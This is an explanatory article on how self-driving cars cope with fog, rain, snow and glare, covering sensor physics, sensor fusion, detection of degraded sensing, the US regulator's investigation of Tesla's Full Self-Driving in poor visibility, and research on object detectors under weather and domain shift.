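# Self-driving cars in unfamiliar weather and conditions, and how they handle other drivers' mistakes

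## How a self-driving car works and where it is allowed to drive

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving, using data from cameras and other sensors. The best-known operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as a project inside Google and now sells rides in American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel. By its own count, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. The software learned much of its skill from recordings of earlier driving, which leads critics to make two complaints. They say the cars are brittle, driving well in the conditions of the recordings but badly when the weather, place or road is different. They also say the cars cannot judge other road users, especially their mistakes, as a human driver would. To assess whether a crash or an experiment supports either complaint, one has to know which part of the system failed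 and whether a person was responsible for watching it.

### Who is doing the driving

The usual terms for describing driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its standard J3016 defines six levels of automation, based on how much of the driving the system does and what it leaves to the person.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
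| 0 | Gives warnings, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Does all of the driving within set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all of the driving within set conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot go on | Nothing; the car may be empty |
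| 5 | Does all of the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise and stays responsible for. From level 3 upwards, the standard uses the term "automated driving system" for a system that does all of the driving within set conditions, while nobody has to watch the road. The levels describe how duties are divided between the human and the system, and are a poor guide to how well the system drives. For example, a level 2 system may handle a street that a level 4 shuttle built for one fixed loop could not.

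A Waymo robotaxi is at level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla offers to owners of its ordinary cars, is at level 2 despite its name. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls it a "partial automation system" in a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*.

The two therefore provide evidence about different things. When a supervised Tesla completes a trip without incident, the driver may have braked in time to prevent a crash, so a good record can hide software errors that drivers corrected. A crash can also reflect a driver's inattention. The NHTSA letter concerns nine crashes in reduced visibility. According to the regulator, the drivers may not have known that the system could no longer handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for taking over. The regulator counts a crash if the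 system was on at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began. A narrower rule would miss cases in which the driver switched the system off by grabbing the wheel just before impact.

A Waymo car has no human driver to correct its mistakes, so its crashes and stoppages reflect the performance of the automated system and the staff who support it. This record covers only the places and conditions the company chose. Tesla's customers drive on a much wider range of roads and in more kinds of weather, but their record also reflects human corrections, so the two records aren't interchangeable.

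Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interprets the phrase as aimed at Tesla, though Waymo's post does not name the company. Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in criticizing its rivals' approach. Still, a system that does well under supervision may do badly without it, and supervised miles alone cannot show whether it will.

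### One braking car, from sensor to brake pedal

To see what the software has to do, suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) on a dry street, 30 metres behind another car at the same speed. The car ahead brakes hard, slowing by 6 metres per second every second. These figures are illustrative but realistic for city traffic.

A self-driving car first uses sensors to detect what is around it. Cameras record the brake lights of a car ahead. Lidar measures the distance to that car by timing the return of laser pulses. If a pulse returns after about 200 nanoseconds, the car is about 30 metres away, because light travels about 60 metres in that time, there and back. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the other car's relative speed from the change in their frequency. Waymo uses all three and lists the need for several kinds of sensor first among its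 ten lessons. Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021.

Perception turns these readings into a list of objects, lanes and free space. One entry might describe a car 30 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 15 metres per second and slowing, with its brake lights on. The software has to track each object over time because a single snapshot shows where it is but not how it has moved. After half a second, the car ahead has slowed to 12 metres per second, but the gap has shrunk by only 75 centimetres. A system that tracked only distance would therefore detect the braking later than one that also used the brake lights and speed reading.

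Trajectory prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. It usually produces several possible futures, with a probability for each. If the car ahead is braking, for example, it might stop in its lane, slow and turn into a driveway, or its driver might release the brake. Stopping would take that car about 19 metres and two and a half seconds.

The planner then chooses the robotaxi's own path and speed. In the worst predicted case, the robotaxi has 49 metres in which to stop, made up of the 30-metre gap and the 19 metres the other car covers while braking. At 15 metres per second, the robotaxi travels 7.5 metres if the brakes take half a second to act. Keeping 5 metres clear behind the stopped car leaves about 36 metres for braking. The required deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance, or 225 ÷ 72, so the robotaxi must slow by about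 3.1 metres per second every second. Good tyres on dry asphalt allow more than twice that. The planner may also evaluate a lane change, and it has to allow for a car close behind that could hit the robotaxi if the robotaxi brakes too sharply.

Control, the last stage, converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle, measures what the car does and corrects any difference from the plan. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so a poor first guess does little harm if the next one is better. But some errors leave no time for correction. If perception misses the car ahead altogether, the later stages can't respond to it. On ice, where its tyres might slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, the robotaxi needs about 112 metres to stop, however good the plan is.

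### Which parts learn, and from what

Perception is almost entirely learned. Engineers train neural networks on recorded sensor readings in which people, increasingly with the help of other software, have labeled the cars, pedestrians and lanes. Trajectory prediction is also learned. The model receives about a second of recorded traffic and predicts the next few seconds, and the training program compares the prediction with what the road users did in the recording.

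Developers build planners in different ways. Many use imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded human driving. They also train the model in simulation, rewarding progress and penalizing collisions, and commonly keep some hand-written rules and checks. Control relies mostly on conventional engineering equations.

In practice, the stages can share a lot. In the Training Data podcast episode *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive says one large model underlies the driving software, the simulator in which it practises and the "critic" that assesses its driving.

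An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor readings to a driving path, without separately built stages. Training adjusts every part of the network towards good driving, and no information is lost between stages. For example, a list of objects may leave out a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, but a network that works directly from the images can, at least in principle, use it. However, engineers find it harder to tell which part went wrong, and a separate safety check has no list of objects to work from.

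In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai argues against relying only on a network trained end to end, because even the largest AI models "still hallucinate" and a car on the road cannot take back a wrong answer and try again. This is a sound reason not to drive without an independent check, but it doesn't rule out end-to-end training. A separately built perception network can also report things that are not there, and a system trained end to end can still output a list of objects for another program to check.

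### Four terms for unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Someone who learned to drive in a dry, flat town faces a similar shift when driving in the mountains in January, because they have to apply the same skills to unfamiliar roads.

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. For example, a perception network generalises when it recognises a delivery van model released after the network's training ended.

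Brittleness is a failure to generalise in which a small change causes a large loss of performance. A phone is brittle in this way if it unlocks for its owner's face every morning but fails to unlock when the owner puts on sunglasses. Distribution shift describes only the data, so it takes an experiment or a crash record to show that a shift led to brittleness in the model's response.

The long tail is the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common, such as a mattress in the middle lane or a horse on a slip road. More driving helps, but it cannot supply an example of every kind. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd event, each occurring at random once in 100 million miles on average, a fleet would meet an odd event about every 10,000 miles. Yet after 270 million miles, about as far as Waymo had driven by the middle of 2026, it would still not have met about 670 of the 10,000 kinds.

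### Where the car may go

Developers of automated systems deal with much of this by restricting where the car drives. The operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds, times and weather in which a system is designed to drive. In October 2026, for instance, Waymo was serving 24 square miles of Las Vegas. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions the company's cars could handle, and described snowier winter weather as work in progress.

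Waymo expands the domain in stages. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the company begins with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. The cars then drive without staff at the wheel but carry only employees. Next, Waymo admits members of the public from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, the last of these steps took from February to August 2026. Waymo also returns to testing with a specialist in the car when it fits the system to a new vehicle, as it did with the Hyundai Ioniq 5 that summer. Regulators can shrink the domain. California has barred Waymo from its freeways since 11 November 2026.

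Even inside its domain, a car will sometimes meet a situation it cannot resolve. A level 4 system must then reach a safe stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, without help from anyone in the car. Ideally the car pulls over to the kerb, but it may have to stop in its lane if a sensor fails or the software cannot interpret the road ahead. How safe that is depends on the lane. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stopped at intersections during a power cut and stuck at railway crossings.

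Remote assistance exists largely to get such cars moving. A person at a desk looks through the car's cameras and answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a way round. The car's own software continues to steer and brake. This works far better for a stationary car than in an emergency, because a robotaxi moving at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres in the ten seconds a remote worker might need to make sense of a scene. In the braking example above, the car has to respond without remote help. A trip without a driver may still have involved human judgement, and a count of driverless miles does not show how often this happens.

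### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo has by far the largest driverless service in the United States. Published city counts differ, mostly because the company keeps adding cities. Quartz (2026) listed eleven in July: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. In September, Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave a total of 14. Waymo also had riders in Las Vegas by October, which brought the total to 15, and Newsweek reported the same number on 17 November.

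Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 cars in May, according to US safety filings cited in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026). The company provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Competitors are well behind. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in February that Tesla's and Amazon's Zoox robotaxi services were still testing in only a few US cities. Tesla's robotaxis are separate from the supervised system in its customers' cars. Alvarez noted that by July Zoox was preparing to open rides to the public in Austin and Miami. In China, Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022.

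Most of Waymo's cities are in the warm south and west of the country. Phoenix and Las Vegas are in the desert, where the hazards are glare, heat and blowing dust. San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego have mild winters and dry summers, and San Francisco is often foggy. The nine cities in Texas, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee have hot, humid summers and torrential rain. Only Denver, where the service opened to the public in September, regularly gets heavy snow, so nearly all of the 270 million miles were driven in places where snow-covered roads are rare or unknown.

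## What fog, rain, snow and glare do to the sensors

Fog, cloudbursts, dust and glare in Waymo's cities affect a self-driving car's sensors first. If too little light from the car ahead reaches the camera or lidar, the perception software may miss that car. Part of this loss comes from the physics of light and radio waves, and no software can recover it.

### How fog weakens images and lidar returns

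The water droplets in fog, typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across, scatter light out of its path. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that enters it, so the amount that gets through falls exponentially with distance. After R metres the fraction left is exp(−aR), where a, the attenuation coefficient, is larger in denser fog.

Contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background, matters most for a camera. Fog scatters away light from the object and scatters daylight into the lens, which adds a grey haze to the picture. Together, these effects multiply the contrast by exp(−aR), where R is the distance to the object and a is the fog's extinction coefficient. Visibility, V, is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, so exp(−aV) = 0.05 and V = ln(20)/a, or roughly 3/a.

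Fog affects lidar more because the pulse crosses it twice. Even in clear air, the return weakens with the square of the distance, since the light spreads out on its way back from the object. The strength of the return is therefore proportional to exp(−2aR)/R², where R is the distance to the object and a is the fog's attenuation coefficient.

If visibility is 100 metres, a is about 0.03 per metre, so for a car 50 metres away, aR is 1.5. The camera image keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of the car's contrast. The lidar receives exp(−3), or about 5%, of the return it would get from the same car in perfectly clear air. The R² term cancels because it is the same with and without fog.

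*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving scenes in fog, uses this density and two others. The table applies the formulas to all three. The last column gives the distance in fog at which an object would produce as weak a lidar return as it does at 200 metres in clear air, where the lidar can just detect it.

| Visibility | a (per metre) | Contrast left at 50 m | Lidar return left at 50 m | Lidar range (200 m in clear air) |
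|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 17% | 64 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 5% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.25% | 31 m |

A stronger laser helps surprisingly little in poor visibility. Quadrupling its power would double its range in clear air, from 200 to 400 metres, but would increase it only from 48 to 62 metres when visibility is 100 metres.

The car therefore has to slow down. A car that detects a stationary vehicle 48 metres ahead can stop in time from about 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), assuming a half-second brake delay, a 5-metre margin and hard braking on a dry road. That speed is fast enough for most city streets but too slow for normal motorway traffic. Rain or ice on the road lowers the safe speed further.

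Changing the laser's wavelength does not solve lidar's problems in dense fog. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) cites earlier research which found that, at visibilities below 500 metres, fog weakened laser light equally at all wavelengths between 600 and 1500 nanometres. The benchmark compared four automotive lidars in a fog chamber big enough for a realistic street scene.

How well a lidar detects an object in fog depends partly on how much light the object reflects back to it. For *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), researchers filled a French test chamber with fog until visibility was 10 metres, then measured lidar returns as the fog cleared. On the lidar's reflectivity scale of 0 to 255, a pedestrian dummy and a car without its number plate both scored between 0 and 35. Retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, score far higher. A lidar may therefore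 still detect a reflective road sign in fog when it can no longer detect a person standing next to the sign.

### False returns from fog and snow

Fog also sends some of the laser light back to the sensor. The lidar receives the sum of the object's return and the fog's, and if the fog's is stronger, the lidar may record a point in mid-air and miss the object. *FogDrive* simulates this by replacing the object's point with a nearer one. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) criticizes simulations that calculate the fog's return from visibility alone, because droplet size also affects the return. Two fogs in which a person can see equally far may therefore produce different numbers of false lidar points.

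Snowflakes are much larger than fog droplets, and a single flake can produce its own lidar return. The returned light falls with the square of distance, so a surface 2 metres from the sensor returns 625 times as much light as the same surface 50 metres away. A nearby flake can therefore register even if it blocks only a small part of the beam. A cluster of these returns may look like an obstacle and make the car brake unnecessarily. Many lidars reduce the problem by recording several returns from each pulse, so they can detect both a flake and a vehicle behind it.

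Measurements in natural snow fit this account. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* found that in snowfall, lidar had a shorter detection range, more points close to the sensor and weaker returns on average. Heavy snow seemed to affect a 1550-nanometre lidar more than a 905-nanometre one, but lidars can differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that wavelength was the cause.

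Software can remove many false points, since a snowflake usually produces an isolated point while a car produces a dense group. But a thin or distant object also produces few points, so an aggressive filter may delete it along with the snow.

### What ROADVIEW measured

ROADVIEW, a European research project on automated driving in bad weather, tested filters that remove false lidar points. According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026), the filters improved semantic segmentation (labelling every point as road, car, pedestrian and so on) by about 5% and object detection by up to 2%. The gains may be small because a filter cannot restore real points that the weather has removed.

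The project ran its final tests in a hall in Roding, Germany, that can produce 120 millimetres of rain an hour and fog with a visibility of about 7 metres. In fog that dense, the lidar return from a car 10 metres away would be about one five-thousandth as strong as in clear air. CCAM does not report how far away the project's system could detect objects in those conditions, so the tests do not yet show how fast a car could safely drive in them.

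For rain, the researchers also used sprinklers on an outdoor track, with targets 10 to 112 metres from the sensors. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes how they recorded rain intensity, droplet size, wind and visibility. These measurements let readers compare the results with other tests, which they couldn't do from a label such as "heavy rain".

Data from real snow is harder to collect. The project's Snowy Scenes dataset, from Finland, has more than 22,000 samples, but they come from only 14.4 kilometres of driving. That is roughly one sample every 65 centimetres, so many of them must show nearly the same scene. Project coordinator Eren Aksoy of Lund University described plans for a larger dataset covering about 800 kilometres and all four seasons.

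### Why radar works in fog but shows less detail

Radar has an advantage in fog. Automotive radar commonly uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves, so heavy rain weakens the radar signal somewhat.

Radar's long waves also limit the detail it can detect. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that angle covers about 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so the radar may not separate a pedestrian from a parked van beside them. A lidar beam a tenth of a degree wide covers only about 9 centimetres at that distance. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models in bad weather, describes radar as more robust than cameras and lidar but geometrically coarse.

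Radar measures the relative speed of a moving car very well. Stationary objects are harder to tell apart, because a stopped car can produce a return much like that of a bridge or a metal plate in the road. Driver assistance systems have often ignored stationary returns to avoid braking for harmless objects, but this risks ignoring a stopped car.

### Rain, spray, darkness and low sun

Other conditions affect the sensors unevenly, so a car may lose one of them while the rest work normally.

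| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Lower contrast; drops distort the image | Weaker returns, some false points; wet roads reflect pulses away | Somewhat weaker returns |
| Spray from a lorry | May hide the lorry for seconds | False points that can resemble a solid object | Usually little effect |
| Darkness | Noise and motion blur beyond the headlights | Little effect, as lidar supplies its own light | No effect |
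| Low sun | Glare and washed-out areas | Some extra background light | No effect |

Low sun can wash out part of a camera image. Each pixel can hold only so much charge, and once it is full, more light doesn't change its reading. That part of the image turns uniformly white, hiding even a pedestrian in front of the sun. A shorter exposure helps, but it darkens the rest of the scene, and a pedestrian in the shade may then be too dark to detect.

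### Dirt and ice on the sensors

Fog interferes most with detecting distant objects, whereas a layer of mud or ice on the sensor housing interferes at every distance. Such a layer can also form quickly. *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?* (Aksoy) presents two sets of readings from a drive in wet, sticky snow, which show the lidar and camera deteriorating within 8.5 seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 130 metres in that time. The radar deteriorated too, but more gradually. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes research on how deposits weaken radar signals.

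Manufacturers fit washer nozzles, air jets, small wipers and heaters to keep sensors clear. On ordinary cars, the windscreen wipers also clean the glass in front of the forward cameras, but cameras elsewhere often have no wiper. Zachary Shahan, a Tesla owner and clean-energy news editor, wrote in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Camera & Weather Problem Is Serious* that water left after rain can make the reversing camera useless. He also said that in some bad weather Full Self-Driving would not start or gave a warning. This is one driver's experience, but it suggests that the system detects some of the conditions it cannot handle.

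### What sensor fusion can restore

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. A simple version weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error, so less precise readings count for less. Suppose a camera in fog puts a car 42 metres away, with a typical error of 4 metres, while the radar puts it 50 metres away, with a typical error of half a metre. The combined estimate is 49.9 metres, so the poor camera reading barely changes it. But if the software assumed that the camera was still as precise as the radar, the estimate would be 46 metres. Good fusion therefore depends on knowing how badly the weather has affected each sensor.

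Sensor fusion cannot supply information that no sensor recorded. Radar, for example, may detect a car in glare but cannot detect the colour of the traffic light beside it. A second sensor also helps less if the same weather impairs both. If a camera and a lidar each missed 10% of objects and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1% of objects. But fog makes the same distant objects hard for both to detect, so the share that both miss could approach 10%. Radar is useful in fog largely because it tends to fail for different reasons than cameras and lidar do.

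ROADVIEW also experimented with roadside sensors that send their readings to the car by radio. These can provide information that the car's own sensors miss, but only on roads equipped with them.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Elon Musk has argued that conflicting readings from different sensors confuse the system and create more risk than relying on one kind, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written Chinese motoring column. Tesla also tried a high-precision radar of its own in some Model S and Model X cars, but concluded that radar added more noise than useful information. The concern is reasonable, because if radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice could mean braking hard on a motorway for a bridge.

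There is also a good practical argument for relying mainly on cameras, because lane markings, traffic lights and most signs are designed to be seen, and radar cannot read them. If fog is too thick for a car to drive by camera, the car may therefore have to slow down or stop even if it has radar.

But a disagreement between sensors is also useful evidence that one of them has failed. If radar tracks a moving car that has vanished from the camera image, the software has a reason to slow down. A camera-only system has to detect the failure from the same poor images. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) cites earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk about rain and sunlight blinding the cameras. Musk reportedly conceded in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no available radar was good enough. Such radars have since become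 common, which weakens that defence.

Tesla has also tried to get more information from its cameras. In April 2025, the company said it had eliminated the effect of glare with "direct photon counting", which appears to mean that the network uses raw sensor values before ordinary image processing discards detail. This could help considerably, but noise still limits how far the cameras can see in fog. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies randomly by about 100. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, an object that would change the count by 10,000 in clear air changes it by about 500 at 100 metres, which stands out from the noise. At 200 metres it changes the count by only about 25, which does not. Averaging many pixels extends the range somewhat. Raw values also cannot restore detail where glare has saturated the pixels.

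The column also reports that version 15 of Full Self-Driving, released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather. Slowing down is the right response if the software can tell how far the cameras can see.

### How a car can tell that its sensors have failed

Degradation detection software is meant to detect when sensor data is no longer good enough. This is hard because a camera image with no visible car may show an empty road or a road with a car hidden in fog. A network can also misread a degraded image with high confidence, for reasons a later section explains. The software therefore has to check for other signs, such as blurred edges, missing lane markings, or lidar returns from the road that stop closer to the car than usual.

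ROADVIEW built a detector of this kind into a test car. It estimates visibility from lidar and slipperiness with a learned model, and compares both with the limits of the operational design domain. ROADVIEW's control software uses these estimates to calculate braking distance and limit speed. If conditions go beyond the limits, the car makes a safe stop.

Making a poor-visibility detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more dangerous conditions. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of every 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. It would produce about ten false alarms for every true one, and drivers might learn to ignore them. In a car with no driver, false alarms mean needless stops, sometimes in a live traffic lane.

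### The US investigation of Tesla

The best-known case about whether a system detects its own degraded sensing involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the system on. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

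On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek (2026) describes this type of analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The investigation then covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents.

In 2024, NHTSA questioned whether Tesla's system reacted appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, the allegation was more specific: the degradation detection system failed to recognise that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. The driver's duty to supervise is a weaker defence against this allegation, because a driver may rely on the system to report a problem that isn't obvious from behind the wheel.

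NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert one second before impact is of little use, since many drivers need longer than that just to start braking. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is good at tracking a moving vehicle ahead, so it might have helped in some of these crashes, but NHTSA has not published enough detail to tell.

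Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count also isn't a crash rate. People crash in fog and glare too, and a fair comparison would require knowing how far Teslas drove in those conditions with the system on.

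In July 2026, NHTSA asked for much more evidence, including monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a full answer would not allow a comparison between weather conditions. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how often the degradation detector misses bad conditions or raises false alarms. Those error rates would show directly whether the detector works.

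NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether the company had tested the effect on drivers. A yellow message with no sound is easier to miss, although Tesla may have wanted to make frequent alerts less tiresome. The agency asked Tesla to say whether some of its public statements were accurate, including Musk's claim that the system "can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to watch for fog.

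The request that drew the most attention was for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA said the document seemed particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone cannot show what Tesla knew.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the details of each crash and the design of the alerts. On 5 December 2026, 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as open.

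## Why object detectors fail in unfamiliar weather and places

Perception software may miss a car in fog or glare even when a person could still pick it out. The software relies on an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object and labels it, for example as a car or a pedestrian. Some of the detector's failures come from what it learned in training, so better sensors alone won't fix them.

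### How a detector learns

Engineers train a detector on thousands of images or lidar scans in which people have drawn the correct boxes around objects. The network outputs its own boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss adds up the errors, such as missed objects, wrong labels and badly placed boxes. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times.

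The loss depends only on the training images, so the detector may learn any pattern that helps it find objects in them. If nearly all the images come from sunny days, a dark shadow on the road indicates a car almost as reliably as wheels and windows do, and the detector may depend on it. On cloudy days the shadow disappears, and the detector may miss a car that is in plain view. Adding more sunny images would not help, because the shadow is a reliable sign of a car in those too.

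Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP), from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, and many tests require at least 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a box finds more objects but also lets in more false ones. AP summarises this trade-off by averaging the share of boxes that are correct as the share of objects found rises. Some tests require much more overlap than others, so scores from different tests are not comparable.

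### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Distribution shift can change the inputs without changing how they should be labeled. A car looks different in snow than in sunshine, but a person would label it a car in both. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The correct answer for the same input can also differ between places. A lidar behind a car receives points mainly from its rear, so the detector has to estimate the car's length from patterns in its training data. If cars with similar rears are typically 4 metres long in one country and 5 metres in another, the best estimate depends on the country. Lecture notes by Tian (2024) call this posterior drift, and give each kind of shift its own term in a formula that bounds the error. Unlabelled recordings from the new place can reveal covariate shift, which is a change in the inputs, but generally not posterior drift, because they lack the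 correct answers.

### A limit on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when it moves from one setting to another. They considered a simple yes-or-no classifier, which might decide whether a patch of an image contains part of a car. If S is the old setting, T the new one and h the classifier, then

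error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the share of cases that h gets wrong in the old setting.

The second term measures the difference between the settings. Two classifiers of the kind the engineers are using may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and the quantity d is twice the largest such gap in disagreement rates for any pair. Disagreement matters because a classifier that relies on shadows and one that relies on wheels may agree on nearly every sunny image but disagree on cloudy ones.

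The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates that a single classifier can achieve across the two settings. It is large if fog has hidden the cars completely, or if the same patch means different things in the two settings.

Suppose h is wrong on 4% of patches in clear weather, and the best single classifier is wrong on 3% in clear weather and 5% in fog, so λ is 8%. In clear weather, the two classifiers disagree on at most 7% of patches, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Suppose also that d is 0.4, so that no pair's rate of disagreement changes by more than 20 percentage points between clear weather and fog. The two then disagree on at most 27% of patches in fog. The best single classifier is wrong on 5% there, so h is wrong on at most 32%, which is the sum of h's 4% error in clear weather, the 20-point change in disagreement, and the 8% for λ. The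 general proof follows the same steps.

Engineers can estimate d without labels by training another classifier to tell the two settings apart. If the best one they can build misclassifies 40% of clear patches and 40% of foggy patches, d is about 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4), or 0.4. If it makes no mistakes, d is 2.

That is a serious problem for modern networks, which can easily distinguish a foggy image from a clear one. Half of d is then close to 100%, so the formula's upper limit on the error is above 100% and rules nothing out. Estimating d from a finite sample adds a further allowance to the limit. With 10,000 unlabelled examples from each setting, this allowance is already about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence, even for a very simple family of classifiers (one with a VC dimension, a measure of complexity, of 10).

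The formula gives an upper limit on error, so it also doesn't predict failure. In the example, the true error in fog might be 6%. Engineers can't check λ without labels from the new setting, so they may not notice if a method that makes the two settings look alike increases λ. Because the formula limits an average over yes-or-no answers, it doesn't cover badly sized boxes, and an error rate of 5% could consist entirely of missed pedestrians. Its main use is to separate the possible causes of a failure, which experiments then have to measure.

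### Early tests of weather and place

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied 15 kinds of simulated damage to images, including blur, noise, frost and snow, each at five strengths. They tested Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities. The detector's score fell from 36.4 on clean images to an average of 12.2 on damaged ones.

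The amount an image changed poorly predicted how much the detector suffered. Impulse noise had a drastic effect despite altering only a few pixels, whereas fog alters almost every pixel but leaves the local structure in place. Thicker simulated fog still lowered the score, from 30.2 at roughly 600 metres of visibility to 25.1 at roughly 300 metres and 18.7 at roughly 150 metres.

Scores fell less on real photographs. A detector trained on clear-weather images from BDD100K, an American collection of driving videos, scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. However, many of the "rainy" images showed only a wet road. Darkness had a larger effect, and a detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day but 21.5 at night.

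In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar-based detector called PointRCNN on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daylight, and tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. It scored 11.9 on the cars that were easiest to detect, while the same detector trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3.

Most of this loss came from detecting American cars but getting their size wrong. The test counted a car as detected only if the detector's box overlapped the correct one by at least 70% in three dimensions. If a car is 5 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.7 high, and the detector draws a box 4 metres long, 1.7 wide and 1.5 high inside the correct one, the overlap is only 63% and the car counts as missed. When Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its correct size, without changing its position or direction, the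 score rose to 77.1, recovering 89% of the loss. The same correction recovered about 65% of the loss on Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto.

The correction used the true size of every car, which a vehicle on the road would not have. A more practical method used only the average car size in the new place. The researchers stretched the cars in the German scans to match that average and retrained the detector on the altered scans, after which it scored 53.3. Retraining on ten labelled scenes from the new place gave a score of 70.9.

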